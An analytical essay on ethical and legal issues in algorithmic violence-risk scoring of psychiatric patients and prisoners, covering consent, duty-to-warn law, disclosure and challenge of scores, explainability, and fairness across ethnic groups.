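Consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information and the mental capacity to decide, and decides voluntarily. Suppose a hospital has detained a woman with no convictions, and software scores her electronic notes every night, as PRIME or a note-reading model could.

To be informed, a patient would need to know that software scores her, what it predicts, how often it is wrong, and what staff do when it flags someone. Hogan, Davidge and Corabian (2021), in *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race*, argue that AI threatens informed consent because an evaluator who can't tell which parts of a health record the software used, or why, can't explain the assessment to the person. This is a good objection to clinicians who know nothing about the tool, but they shouldn't have to explain every calculation.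 Nobody fully understands how lithium works, yet patients can consent to it because doctors can describe its benefits and side effects. A hospital could similarly tell a patient how many flags are wrong and how often a flag leads to seclusion, if it has measured both.

Many patients on acute wards have the capacity to decide whether a computer may read their notes to predict violence. But capacity depends on the decision being made. A patient who is too ill to weigh up medication may still understand that a computer reads her notes, while another may manage her medication well but believe that the hospital's computers control her thoughts. Capacity also changes during a stay, so a consent form signed on admission, when a patient is probably most unwell, can't establish consent for the following weeks.

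Voluntariness is the hardest condition of consent to meet. The staff who ask a patient to agree also control her leave and influence her discharge, so she may reasonably fear that they will see a refusal as a symptom. The software might also go on scoring her after she refuses. If the hospital would ignore a refusal, it should tell her that it is relying on a legal power rather than ask for her consent.

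Suppose a psychologist offers to interview a prisoner for his parole hearing. He can decline, but he expects the board to hold it against him. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is coercive if turning it down leaves someone worse off than they have a right to be. By that standard, the board is coercing him if it treats the refusal itself as a sign of danger, but may not be if it simply has less evidence in his favour. In England this distinction makes little practical difference, because under the parole test missing evidence counts against him either way.

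The U.S. Supreme Court accepted similar pressure in *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998). Eugene Woodard, who had been sentenced to death, was offered a voluntary interview before his clemency hearing. He objected that he had to choose between incriminating himself and staying silent. The court assumed that the authority would hold his silence against him, but still found that he was not compelled to speak. The ruling concerns the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. A choice can satisfy that privilege without being free enough for medical consent.

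The right to refuse an interview also matters less when tools rely on records. HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, for example, uses a prisoner's age and past behaviour in custody, rather than an interview, to estimate how many violent incidents he will be involved in over the next year.

### Treatment, assessment and the reuse of records

A patient who agrees to treatment, a risk assessment or the reuse of her records has not thereby agreed to the other two. If she tells a nurse about a violent dream because she wants help, she has agreed, at most, to treatment. An interview to find out whether she is dangerous is an assessment, and its result may keep her in hospital. If researchers train a model on her notes five years later, they are reusing her records, mostly to make decisions about other people. English law lets hospitals give detained patients many psychiatric treatments without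 consent, but that power does not determine who else may use the notes.

Data protection law often allows health data to be used without consent. Under the GDPR and its British version, an organisation needs a general legal basis, such as a public task, and must also meet a further condition for health data. These conditions include providing healthcare, a substantial public interest recognised in law, and research with safeguards. The GDPR's preamble advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, as there is on a locked ward. Separate rules for police, prisons and probation services let them use health data without consent when this is strictly necessary for a listed purpose.

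In the United States, the federal HIPAA privacy rule lets hospitals use patient records for treatment and for their own operations, including quality improvement. Using them for research generally requires the patient's permission or a waiver from a review board. A hospital developing a model to predict violence might therefore avoid outside review by calling the work quality improvement.

None of these rules removes the ethical duty to inform patients. One reason to tell a patient about the scoring is to let her refuse, and another is to let her decide what to say. Some patients who know about the software will probably hide their violent thoughts, and a hospital might object that this would make the scores less accurate and treatment harder. But a nurse who keeps quiet about the scoring gains the patient's confidence by misleading her, and patients who discover this may stop confiding in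 anyone. The hospital could explain the scoring on admission, explain it again when the patient is better, and keep psychotherapy notes out of the model.

### Treating a patient and giving evidence against her

Hogan and colleagues note that forensic psychiatrists often find it hard to say who their main client is, because the patient's needs compete with those of courts and the public. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum argued in 1997 that someone who evaluates a person for a court is not acting as that person's doctor. The evaluator's main duties are to tell the truth and to respect the person, which includes explaining whom the evaluator works for and that the interview is not confidential. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law advises that psychiatrists should generally avoid giving expert evidence about patients they treat.

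*Estelle v. Smith* (1981) shows what can happen when nobody tells a defendant how a psychiatric examination may be used. Texas charged Ernest Smith with murder after his accomplice shot a shop worker during a robbery. The judge ordered a psychiatric examination of Smith's fitness to stand trial. James Grigson, who also testified in the *Barefoot* case, interviewed him in jail for about 90 minutes. Nobody warned Smith that his answers could help the state seek his execution, and his lawyers did not know that the interview would cover future danger. After the jury convicted Smith, Grigson testified that he was a severe sociopath who would commit more crimes.

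The U.S. Supreme Court held that Smith could not be executed on the basis of this testimony because the state had violated his privilege against self-incrimination and his right to a lawyer's advice before the interview. The court reasoned that Grigson began as a neutral examiner but became something like an agent of the state when he testified for the prosecution.

The ruling gives psychiatric patients little direct help. It concerned a death sentence, and in *Allen v. Illinois* (1986) the same court held by five votes to four that the privilege against self-incrimination did not apply when Illinois committed "sexually dangerous persons", because the proceedings were civil. A patient facing commitment may therefore have less protection than a murder defendant from having her own words used against her.

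No court appears to have decided whether *Estelle* limits the use of scores calculated from clinical notes. A hospital could argue that the nurse asked her questions to provide care, not to gather evidence. The patient could answer that automatic scoring changes the nurse's role much as testifying changed Grigson's. The patient's argument is strong ethically, because separating treatment from evaluation does little good if the evaluator's software reads everything the therapist writes. It is weaker legally, because the decision in *Estelle* depended on a court having ordered the examination.

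### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Clinicians may also have to break confidentiality to protect someone else. Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff on 27 October 1969. According to the Supreme Court of California's opinion in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, her parents alleged that two months earlier he had told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he meant to kill her. They also alleged that Moore asked the campus police to detain him, that the police let him go because he appeared rational, and that Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents.

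The court decided in July 1976 that the parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her. It held that if therapists determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, they must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. People often call this a "duty to warn", but depending on the case, therapists may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. The court did not decide whether Moore and his colleagues had been negligent.

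Four of the seven justices on the Supreme Court of California supported the full ruling. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, because the therapists had judged Poddar dangerous. But he would not have made therapists liable for dangers they *should* have predicted, since psychiatrists could not predict violence reliably. Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would commit more people unnecessarily.

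*Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* (Herbert and Young, 2002) reports that the duty to protect became law across much of the United States within about a decade. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counts 37 states with statutes, some requiring an imminent danger and others a serious one. Some statutes oblige clinicians to act, while others only permit it. Between 27 and 33 states impose a duty, depending on how researchers classify the laws. *The Tarasoff Rule* lists six states with neither a statute nor a court ruling, including Kansas and Maine, though some may have acted since.

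| Rule | Example | Could a flag alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient must have made a specific threat against an identifiable victim | Colorado, in cases from the 1980s | No |
| The therapist must act on a serious danger that professional standards would reveal | California's ruling of 1976 | Possibly |
| The therapist must protect foreseeable victims, even without a specific threat | Washington, in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) | Possibly |
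| The therapist may disclose a danger to the authorities but need not warn the victim | Texas, in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999) | No |

California narrowed its rule in 1985 with a statute under which therapists are generally liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A state appeal court held in 2004 that a threat passed on by a close relative can count, but a risk score is much further from the patient's own words than a relative's report is.

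English courts have allowed disclosure without imposing a general duty to warn. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a patient who had killed five people sought a transfer from a secure hospital. His solicitors hired the psychiatrist Henry Egdell, who found that the patient still had a dangerous interest in home-made bombs. The solicitors withdrew the application and did not pass on the report, so Egdell sent it to the hospital. The Court of Appeal held that the public interest justified this breach of confidence.

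### Whether a flag creates a duty

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled that an automated flag triggers a duty to warn or that ignoring such a flag is negligent. Existing cases suggest how a court might approach both questions.

A flag that names no victim would rarely be enough to create a duty to warn. *The Duty to Warn and the Liability of Mental Health Care Providers* describes *Brady v. Hopper*, which followed John Hinckley's attempt to assassinate President Reagan in 1981. A federal court in Colorado held that a therapist had no duty without specific threats against identifiable people. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in county custody had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day of his release. California's highest court similarly held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbours, because the boy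 had not said which child he would kill. A parole score gives the authorities even less information about who might be harmed.

False alarms are another reason not to send a warning based on a flag alone. If the hypothetical hospital sent a warning after every flag, about 98 of every 100 would be about patients who would not have harmed anyone that day. These warnings would frighten people and expose patients' medical histories while barely improving safety. Clinicians do better to treat a flag as a reason to look for evidence that does trigger the duty to warn, such as a named target or a weapon.

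Under the 1976 wording, though, a flag might help show what a therapist *should* have determined. If most clinics adopted a well-tested tool, a court could find that a competent therapist would have checked its output. Better tools would then weaken Mosk's objection and expand the therapist's duty.

Liability for ignoring a flag seems more likely on a ward, where a claimant would not need *Tarasoff* because hospitals already owe their patients reasonable care. If software flagged a man, a nurse dismissed the alert unread, and he broke another patient's jaw an hour later, the injured patient's lawyer would have a time-stamped record of the alert. The hospital could reply that nearly all such flags are wrong. That would be a good reason not to seclude the man, but a poor reason not to spend two minutes with him. The lawyer would still have to show that those two minutes would probably have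 prevented the attack.

Clinicians can also be held liable for disclosing too much. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist who was liable for breach of confidentiality after giving a warning. If staff fear being sued mainly for failing to act, they may treat each flag as an order instead of using their own judgment. A hospital could reduce that fear with a written rule that a flag requires only that a nurse briefly check on the patient and record the findings.

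### What forensic clinicians recommend

Hogan and colleagues were replying to the psychiatrist Richard Cockerill, who wrote in 2020 about the ethical implications of AI in violence risk assessment. Cockerill imagined a young man called Kyle who becomes interested in cannibalism after watching *The Silence of the Lambs*. An algorithm flags him from publicly available information, and a physician detains him in hospital, which he calls "a terrible injustice". Cockerill thought the case showed a conflict between privacy and the duty to protect people.

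Hogan and colleagues agree that privacy will become a bigger concern if such tools scan the general public, but they see little new in the physician's position, because police already bring people to hospital for good and bad reasons and the physician must assess each person independently. They think AI threatens autonomy most where patients have a clearer right to consent, as in a voluntary forensic evaluation. They are right that the physician should assess independently, but perhaps too confident that this will happen. A doctor who learns that software has flagged Kyle may find it hard to assess him without being influenced by the flag.

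They also dispute Cockerill's claim that reliable assessment of violence remains elusive, because validated tools consistently do better than unstructured clinical judgement. All three work in forensic or threat assessment in Alberta and describe themselves as supporters of actuarial methods, which makes their cautions more persuasive. They would not let AI operate independently. They recommend that evaluators learn the history of risk assessment before studying computer science, and they want better evidence for graver decisions. They prefer tools based on meaningful risk factors, such as attitudes that condone violence, and tools that help staff choose an intervention. Using such risk factors would also make consent easier, because a clinician can explain to a patient why these attitudes matter.

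Olawade, Ayoola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence in forensic mental health* that legal and ethical protections for confidentiality limit the data available for training models, which can make the models less accurate for the wider population. They also warn that compulsory monitoring through apps or wearable devices could make patients distrustful and less willing to take part in treatment.

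That warning is plausible, but there seems to be little direct evidence of what detained patients think about automatic violence scoring. In Scurich and John's survey, former patients and psychiatrists weighed needless restraint very differently, which suggests that clinicians should not guess at patients' views. Researchers could ask patients, after discharge, whether they knew about the scoring and whether it changed what they told staff.

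### The UK homicide prediction project

The British government has tested whether sensitive records can help predict serious violence. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a letter answering questions about its "Homicide Prediction Project", describes a data science pilot. The pilot combined probation, prison and OASys records with data from the Police National Computer and local police. The ministry wrote that the work was for research only and would not affect anyone's path through the justice system.

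In 2025 Statewatch published project documents it had obtained, including an agreement with Greater Manchester Police to share "health markers" that the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power". The markers cover mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide, vulnerability and disability. Computer Weekly's *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns* reports that the agreement also lists a person's age when first a victim of crime, including domestic violence. Police markers are not medical records, so a doctor's duty of confidentiality may never have applied to them. But some may exist because a person in crisis, or a worried relative, called the police for help.

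Statewatch alleges that the police shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people, and that the government was building a tool to profile people "before they've done anything". It also cites the documents' reference to "future operationalisation". The ministry told Computer Weekly that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction and would not develop a specific tool for operational use, although the findings might inform other tools. By then it had renamed the project "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to The Guardian's *UK creating ‘murder prediction’ tool to identify people most likely to kill* (2025).

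The Ministry of Justice was slow to explain itself. In its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), it refused most of a second request because too little had changed since the first, and said it had carried out no internal reviews. It also promised Computer Weekly a report, which Setchi and colleagues published on 16 December 2025.

The study by Setchi and colleagues supports the ministry on its main point, since everyone in it had a conviction. The outcome was a further conviction for serious violence over nine years. Some of the dispute may arise because convicted people can also be victims or witnesses, so the ministry could hold data about their victimisation without studying unconvicted people. The study had local police data on only 8% to 9% of the group, or roughly 23,000 people, from two forces, which is harder to reconcile with the range that Statewatch found. That range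 may have been an advance estimate. Setchi and colleagues write that the police shared much less than expected, mainly because of strict rules on how long police may keep records.

The health information was of little use for prediction. The researchers tested answers about mental, physical and psychological health, many of them self-reported. No health variable was among the 100 best predictors for men. For women, psychological problems including depression ranked eighth, but none of the four variables on psychiatric problems reached the top 40. Violence in prison was a much better predictor. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. Adding local police data to the main model did not improve it.

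These results weaken the case for using health data without consent, because data protection law requires the use to be necessary. The researchers could fairly reply that they had to test the data to learn this, and that better health records might predict more. They sensibly recommend further research, with a thorough legal and ethical review before any change to how the ministry links health data. The people whose records are involved should also have a say. The study lists consultations with police, officials, analysts, an ethics group and 12 senior probation officers, but none with people on probation.

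The promise to use the data only for research also needs a safeguard. Louisiana's TIGER began as a way to direct therapy and training but was later used to bar people from parole. The British researchers anonymised their data before building models, which protects the people in the study but not those whom a later tool might score using the study's findings. The ministry could require a new public assessment, and notice to the people who would be scored, before it uses any such finding in an operational tool.

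The same questions now arise about children. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked which children's health data a new analytics programme would share with schools and police. A minister replied in March that the programme's advisory panel did not exist yet, so it had made no recommendations on data sources or sharing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime Prevention* (2026). The panel had started work by August. To support the programme, the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) cites the figure that 80% of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. A prediction would need to draw on how many children with a caution become prolific offenders, which that figure does not show. Many of the children the programme is meant to help will have no caution, and they or their parents may have given the health information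 to a doctor for a different reason.

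## What people must be told and how they can challenge a score

A prisoner who has no say in whether staff score him may still be able to show that the score is wrong. To do that he needs information, and the institution usually holds most of it.

### Five kinds of disclosure

An institution could tell a person that a score exists, what it is, which data went into it, how the model calculates it from those data, and how accurate such scores have been.

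Suppose a tool gives one point for each of 43 possible facts about a prisoner, and 20 points or more count as high risk. One man should score 19, but his assessor wrongly gives him a point for his co-defendant's assault on an officer. This raises his total to 20 and changes his label from medium to high.

| What he learns | In this example | What he can then do |
|---|---|---|
| That a score exists | The parole board has a risk score in his file | Ask for it before the hearing |
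| The score | 20 points, "high" | Point out that he is at the very bottom of the high band |
| The data | A "yes" beside assault on an officer | Prove that his co-defendant did it |
| How the model works | One point per fact, with "high" starting at 20 | Show that his correct label is medium |
| Evidence of accuracy | 24% of people with 19 points reoffended violently, and 25% of people with 20 | Argue that the difference between the two labels means very little here |

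Someone who can prove that an entry is wrong, but does not know how the model works, may be unable to show that the error mattered. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole by New York's parole board in 2016, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment but could not show its effect because the company kept the weights secret. Staff could have shown the effect without revealing the formula by correcting the answer and running the tool again. A right to a new calculation would not help someone who objects to a weight itself, such as one that counts his youth against him.

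Time is the bigger obstacle on a psychiatric ward, because a DASA score covers one day and a formal appeal would usually come after any seclusion had ended. The patient needs to hear at once which of the seven signs the nurse has recorded, and to have a chance to respond. A patient marked as irritable might explain that staff have had his phone since morning. He may also need access to the records later, because a tribunal could read them when deciding whether to discharge him.

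### A secret score in Massachusetts

Jose Rodriguez raped a student in Massachusetts in 1976, when he was 16. After a court overturned his first conviction, he fled to California while on bail and committed two more sexual offences as an adult. Massachusetts later convicted him again, and he received a life sentence with the possibility of parole. After a hearing in 2019, the parole board denied him parole for the fourth time.

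Massachusetts law requires the state's parole board to consider a risk assessment. The board used the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a commercial tool. As the Massachusetts Parole Board (2022) explained in its court brief, an assessor scores 43 items as 0 or 1, in areas such as criminal history, companions and substance abuse. The total places the prisoner in one of five levels, from very low to very high risk. The assessor may then override the level in either direction.

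Rodriguez received a bar chart and partly redacted comments, but not the full score sheet. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022), a campaign group that filed a brief supporting him, argued that he could not tell which answers might be wrong or whether the assessor had overridden the result. Rodriguez complained that his summary put a comment about avoiding troublesome prisoners beside a "high" rating. EPIC asked the board and the company for a blank form, the manuals and any validation studies. Both refused, calling the details of the tool proprietary.

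Much of this was already public. The board took its description of the tool from a published study, and EPIC's brief cites a blank form on a university website. Rodriguez mainly lacked his own 43 answers, which were facts and judgements about him, not something a company had invented.

EPIC also objected that no public study had tested the LS/CMI on parole applicants in Massachusetts. It argued that the tool is especially unsuited to people sentenced to life as juveniles. They tend to be much older than other prisoners when they are released, which makes reoffending less likely, but according to EPIC the tool ignores age. The tool also raises the score of people who haven't finished school, while Massachusetts prisons give priority for classes to people close to release. A prisoner could therefore be denied a release date because of his score, then be unable to get into the class that would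 lower it because he has no release date. In Rodriguez's case, the board replied, reasonably, that he had also offended as an adult.

EPIC reported that Justice Wendlandt raised the tool's secrecy at the hearing in March 2022. The justice said that the board and the tool's maker presumably knew how it worked, and asked whether only the parole applicant had to rely on outside studies. Wendlandt also asked how using the tool was not arbitrary when, for all the justice knew, it "could be a random number generator".

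In *Jose Rodriguez vs. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the refusal of parole without answering those questions. It reviewed only whether the board had considered Rodriguez's youth at the time of the crime, and found that it had. His objections to the LS/CMI fell outside that review. The court also repeated that Massachusetts prisoners have no federal due process rights in parole, because state law creates no expectation of release. It found that the board's summary of its reasons met the legal standard, "if only barely".

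Someone sentenced to life as a juvenile can get this kind of court review for only one parole refusal, and Rodriguez has used his. The board still uses the LS/CMI. In February 2026, the board's chair told a state body, the Special Commission on Correctional Consolidation & Collaboration (2026), that the LS/CMI was a "validated" tool. The minutes do not name a validation study.

### Psychiatric records in New Jersey

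Prisoners in New Jersey have a stronger claim because the state's parole law creates an expectation of release. A state appeal court held in *Thompson v. State Parole Board* (1986) that they therefore have a limited right to see the records the board uses. But under a rule the board amended in 2012, all medical, psychiatric and psychological records were confidential, so the board could refuse parole because of a psychologist's report the prisoner had never read.

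In January 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that this blanket ban violated due process (*In the Matter of Petition for Rulemaking*, 2026). The board had argued that in practice it followed *Thompson* and considered requests individually. The court replied that prisoners were entitled to rely on the rule as written, and that some might never ask for their records after reading it. The court was also troubled that no advocate could recall the board disclosing such records except under a court order issued after the board had refused parole.

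The board also proposed letting lawyers read the records if they agreed not to discuss them with their clients. This would help little, because a lawyer who reads that a client attacked a teacher at 14 has to ask the client whether it is true. New Jersey prisoners also have no right to a lawyer at parole hearings, and most have none.

The court ordered the board to write a new rule. The board may still withhold a particular document if disclosure would endanger someone, threaten prison security or interfere with the prisoner's rehabilitation. Under *Thompson*, when the board refuses parole, it must also state whether any confidential document played a substantial role, so that an appeal court can check whether withholding the document was justified.

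The case concerned records rather than risk scores, but by the same reasoning a prisoner should normally see a score in a psychologist's report, along with the facts the psychologist relied on. The ruling does not give him a right to the formula or to evidence of its accuracy, which are unlikely to be in his file.

### The EU ruling on explanations and trade secrets

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that implied very good credit, which she could not reconcile with the refusal.

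In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. An organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the prison could tell the man that he would have been rated medium risk without the assault entry.

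The agency had also relied on trade secrecy, but the court held that an organisation cannot decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding information. It must give the disputed information to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Under a rule like this, a Massachusetts judge could have examined the LS/CMI manual even if Rodriguez could not.

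The ruling will help only some prisoners and patients. The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions. Since the SCHUFA case, these can include a score on which a decision-maker draws strongly, but not one that a board properly weighs with other evidence. Prisons carrying out sentences also fall under the separate data protection directive for criminal justice. It gives prisoners a right to see and correct their data, but omits the wording on the "logic involved" that the court was interpreting. Its preamble mentions an explanation of automated decisions, but a preamble alone does not create a binding right. States may also restrict prisoners' access to their data, for instance to avoid obstructing the carrying out of a sentence.

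An ordinary psychiatric hospital falls under the GDPR, so a patient there can normally ask for her score and the data behind it. She could also demand an explanation if flags led almost automatically to seclusion. A forensic hospital might fall under either law, depending on whether it holds the patient to carry out a criminal penalty. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the United Kingdom left the EU.

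The EU's AI Act also lets a person ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were, even if a human made it. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that many papers on the subject overlook this right. It should cover parole tools once the rules for high-risk systems apply. But it is limited to systems on one of the Act's lists, and a ward model would more likely count as high-risk because it is a medical device than because it is on that list. A patient in seclusion could therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act.

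### Correcting OASys entries in England

The Ministry of Justice has published a spreadsheet with some of the OASys calculators, so the formula is not the main obstacle to challenging a score in England. The prisoners quoted in Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* complained mostly about the information staff had entered. Some said their assessments listed the wrong type or number of offences, including much more serious ones, or attributed a co-defendant's details to them. Others said assessors had recorded gang membership without evidence.

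One man said that after he challenged an increase in his risk score, staff accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct in prison that resembles the original crime. If staff treat complaints as a sign of danger, prisoners may be safer not challenging mistakes. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now helps run a social enterprise, said that many people do not know what their assessments contain or get no real chance to respond before staff finalise them. In his experience, staff often ignored objections unless a lawyer pressed them. A man serving a life sentence said his file gathered inaccurate entries like a snowball.

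These accounts are consistent, but they do not show how common the errors are. Statewatch campaigns against such systems, quotes only a few people, and includes no official reply about corrections in its article. HMPPS could estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of assessments with court records.

British data protection law gives prisoners a right to have inaccurate data corrected. The right works best for facts such as a conviction, which can be checked against court records. A label such as "gang member" is partly a judgement, and an assessor can defend it as an honest opinion. The assessor should at least have to record the evidence for it and the prisoner's reply. After any correction, staff should calculate a new score and send it to everyone who received the old one, including the Parole Board.

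### What the UK register discloses

The British government publishes a register of algorithms that public bodies use. In its April 2025 entry on the Violence in Prisons Estimator, HM Prison and Probation Service lists eight inputs, which are the prisoner's age and seven measures of time in custody and past assaults. An estimate of 2 means prisoners with a similar age and history were involved in two incidents on average in the following year. Staff can see how much of the estimate comes from age and how much from past behaviour. They also see a warning when the estimate may be less reliable, for example because the prisoner is new to custody.

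This is much more than Rodriguez could learn from his parole board, but the entry gives no accuracy figures, stating only that the model "significantly outperforms" a prisoner's past assault rate as a predictor. The entry also refers sometimes to incidents a prisoner is "involved in" and sometimes to violence he commits, so a prisoner who has been attacked three times cannot tell whether those attacks raise his estimate.

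The entry also doesn't mention telling prisoners their own estimates. It lists several ways to challenge a decision, including the prison complaints system, the ombudsman and the courts, but a prisoner who doesn't know his estimate can hardly use them to show that the estimate is wrong. The estimates also feed into a tool that staff used for about 133,000 security-category decisions in one year, although a person makes each final decision.

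### Arguments for secrecy

Copyright and contracts already give some protection to companies, which can argue that they would not invest in a tool that competitors were free to copy. A prison service can also build its own tool, as HMPPS did with the estimator. Publishing error rates doesn't help anyone copy a formula, so commercial interest is no reason to hide evidence of accuracy. A prisoner's answers are not the company's secret either. A 2019 Idaho law on tools used before trial, which EPIC cites as a model, goes further. It lets defendants review all the data and calculations behind their scores, and bars anyone who builds or uses such a tool from invoking trade secrecy to stop them.

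People who know how a tool works might also manipulate it, especially in interviews, where a prisoner could rehearse remorse. This is less of a concern for age at first conviction, which nobody can change, or for drug use, since a prisoner who stops using drugs to lower his score is doing what the prison wants. A prison might reasonably withhold the scoring guide for an interview until afterwards, but that does not justify withholding the completed form. Secrecy also does not prevent strategic answers. Narenthiran said that fellow prisoners had warned him that speaking too openly in an OASys assessment could harm his chances of parole.

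The best reason to withhold part of a record is that disclosing it could cause harm. A patient who reads that his sister reported his threats might attack her, and a prisoner who reads his therapist's blunt notes might stop treatment. The hospital or prison can usually prevent this by withholding a passage rather than the whole record. In England, a mental health tribunal may withhold a document from a patient only if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm and withholding it is proportionate. There is less reason to withhold a risk score than the notes, because a score rarely identifies an informant. The decision-maker should not rely on evidence that neither the person nor anyone acting for them can see, because nobody can challenge it on the person's behalf.

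### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Disclosing how a model works is of little use if nobody can understand it. A *post-hoc explanation* is meant to solve this by using a second method to describe what a black box has done. Górski distinguishes several kinds. Some estimate how much each fact contributed to the result, some build a simpler model that imitates the black box, and others find a change in the data that would have reversed the result.

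The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use *interpretable models*, which people can follow directly, instead of black-box models that are explained after the fact. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any other explanation must be wrong about some cases.

The two models in the earlier example of 100 prisoners show how this could mislead someone. Suppose Model A, which flags anyone with three or more convictions, is secret, and the company explains it using Model B, which flags anyone first convicted before 18. The explanation would look fairly good, because the models agree about 80 of the 100 prisoners. But the company would tell the 20 people both models flag that the reason was their age at first conviction, when it was their number of convictions. If one man's record listed a third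 conviction by mistake, the explanation would give him no reason to check that entry.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. This fits the evidence that machine learning rarely predicts violence much better than ordinary regression. HMPPS chose an Explainable Boosting Machine for its estimator and states that it put interpretability and fairness ahead of the most accurate predictions. Models that use nurses' notes might lose more accuracy if simplified, so a hospital should measure that loss before it accepts a black box. An interpretable model can still be kept secret. Rodriguez could not check his LS/CMI total, even though the tool mostly adds up ones and zeros.

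An accurate explanation of how a model produced a score may not help a person challenge it. If a parole board tells a man that his age at first arrest contributed 40% of his score, he has nothing to appeal unless the age is wrong or a rule forbids using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the general point that an accurate explanation is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. An explanation is more useful for an appeal if it identifies a change that would have reversed the result, because it can show that a false entry changed the outcome.

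Górski argues that people need a *justification* as well, meaning reasons that show the decision was right under the law. Górski writes about credit scoring, but the argument is at least as strong for parole, because an English board has to decide whether the risk of serious harm is more than minimal, and a list of weights does not show whether it is.

A justification is not enough by itself either, because a board can write respectable reasons for a refusal it actually based on the score. The man with the wrong assault entry needs to know how his score was calculated to get his label back to medium, and he needs the board's reasons to argue for release even if the label stays high.

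## Equal treatment between groups

Software can flag harmless people from one ethnic group more often than harmless people from other groups, even when their records are correct. A patient treated unfairly in this way has no false entry to challenge, and he could discover the unfairness only if someone compared the tool's errors across groups.

### Aggression predictions in Toronto

*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* (2026) reports this comparison for a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto. Researchers trained models on the records of 17,703 acute patients from January 2016 to May 2022, covering 42,719 days of observation. The best model was a *random forest*, which combines the results of many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.812, about the same as PRIME's.

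The researchers then checked whether the model met a standard called *equalized odds*, which requires the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate in every group. The model did not meet it. The false positive rate was higher for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men, for people the police had brought to emergency care, and for people in unstable or supportive housing. Among groups defined by both ethnicity and gender, Middle Eastern men had the highest false positive rate.

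Nurses at the same hospital made similar errors. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) compared nurses' DASA ratings with recorded incidents for 7,424 patients over 12,650 stays. Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients were more likely than white patients to be rated high risk without becoming violent. When the researchers adjusted for all the factors together, the ethnic differences shrank or were no longer statistically significant. Patients who arrived with the police were still about twice as likely to get a mistaken high rating as those who came on their own. Diagnosis was the strongest predictor of a mistaken high rating, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024). Patients with bipolar, neurodevelopmental or neurocognitive disorders were about three times as likely to get one as patients with depression or anxiety.

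Ethnicity may still matter despite the adjusted result. If the police take Black people to hospital more readily than white people who behave the same way, then comparing only patients who arrived with the police hides the disparity that the police created. Dharma and colleagues therefore treat the ethnic gaps as real and conclude that police admission, housing and severe illness were their main drivers.

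### How incident records can create a gap

An incident log records what staff noticed and chose to write down. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients are violent, both in a minority group and among everyone else. Staff log all the violence, but also log 50 minority patients who only raised their voices. A model trained on this log learns that traits common in the minority group predict incidents, so it gives higher risk scores to harmless patients who share those traits.

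| Patients flagged | Minority group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Not violent, but in the log | 35 of 50 | None |
| Not violent and not in the log | 95 of 850 | 70 of 900 |
| False positive rate according to the log | 11% | 8% |
| Actual false positive rate | 14% | 8% |

A researcher who relied on the log would find a gap of about 3 percentage points, when the real gap is nearly 7. The 35 patients who only raised their voices count as correct flags because the same biased log is used to train and test the model.

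Police referrals could produce a gap between groups even if the log were perfect. Some people arrive with the police because they have just attacked someone, so police arrival may well predict violence on the ward. But if officers also bring in frightened, harmless people from some neighbourhoods more often than from others, the model gives those people higher scores too.

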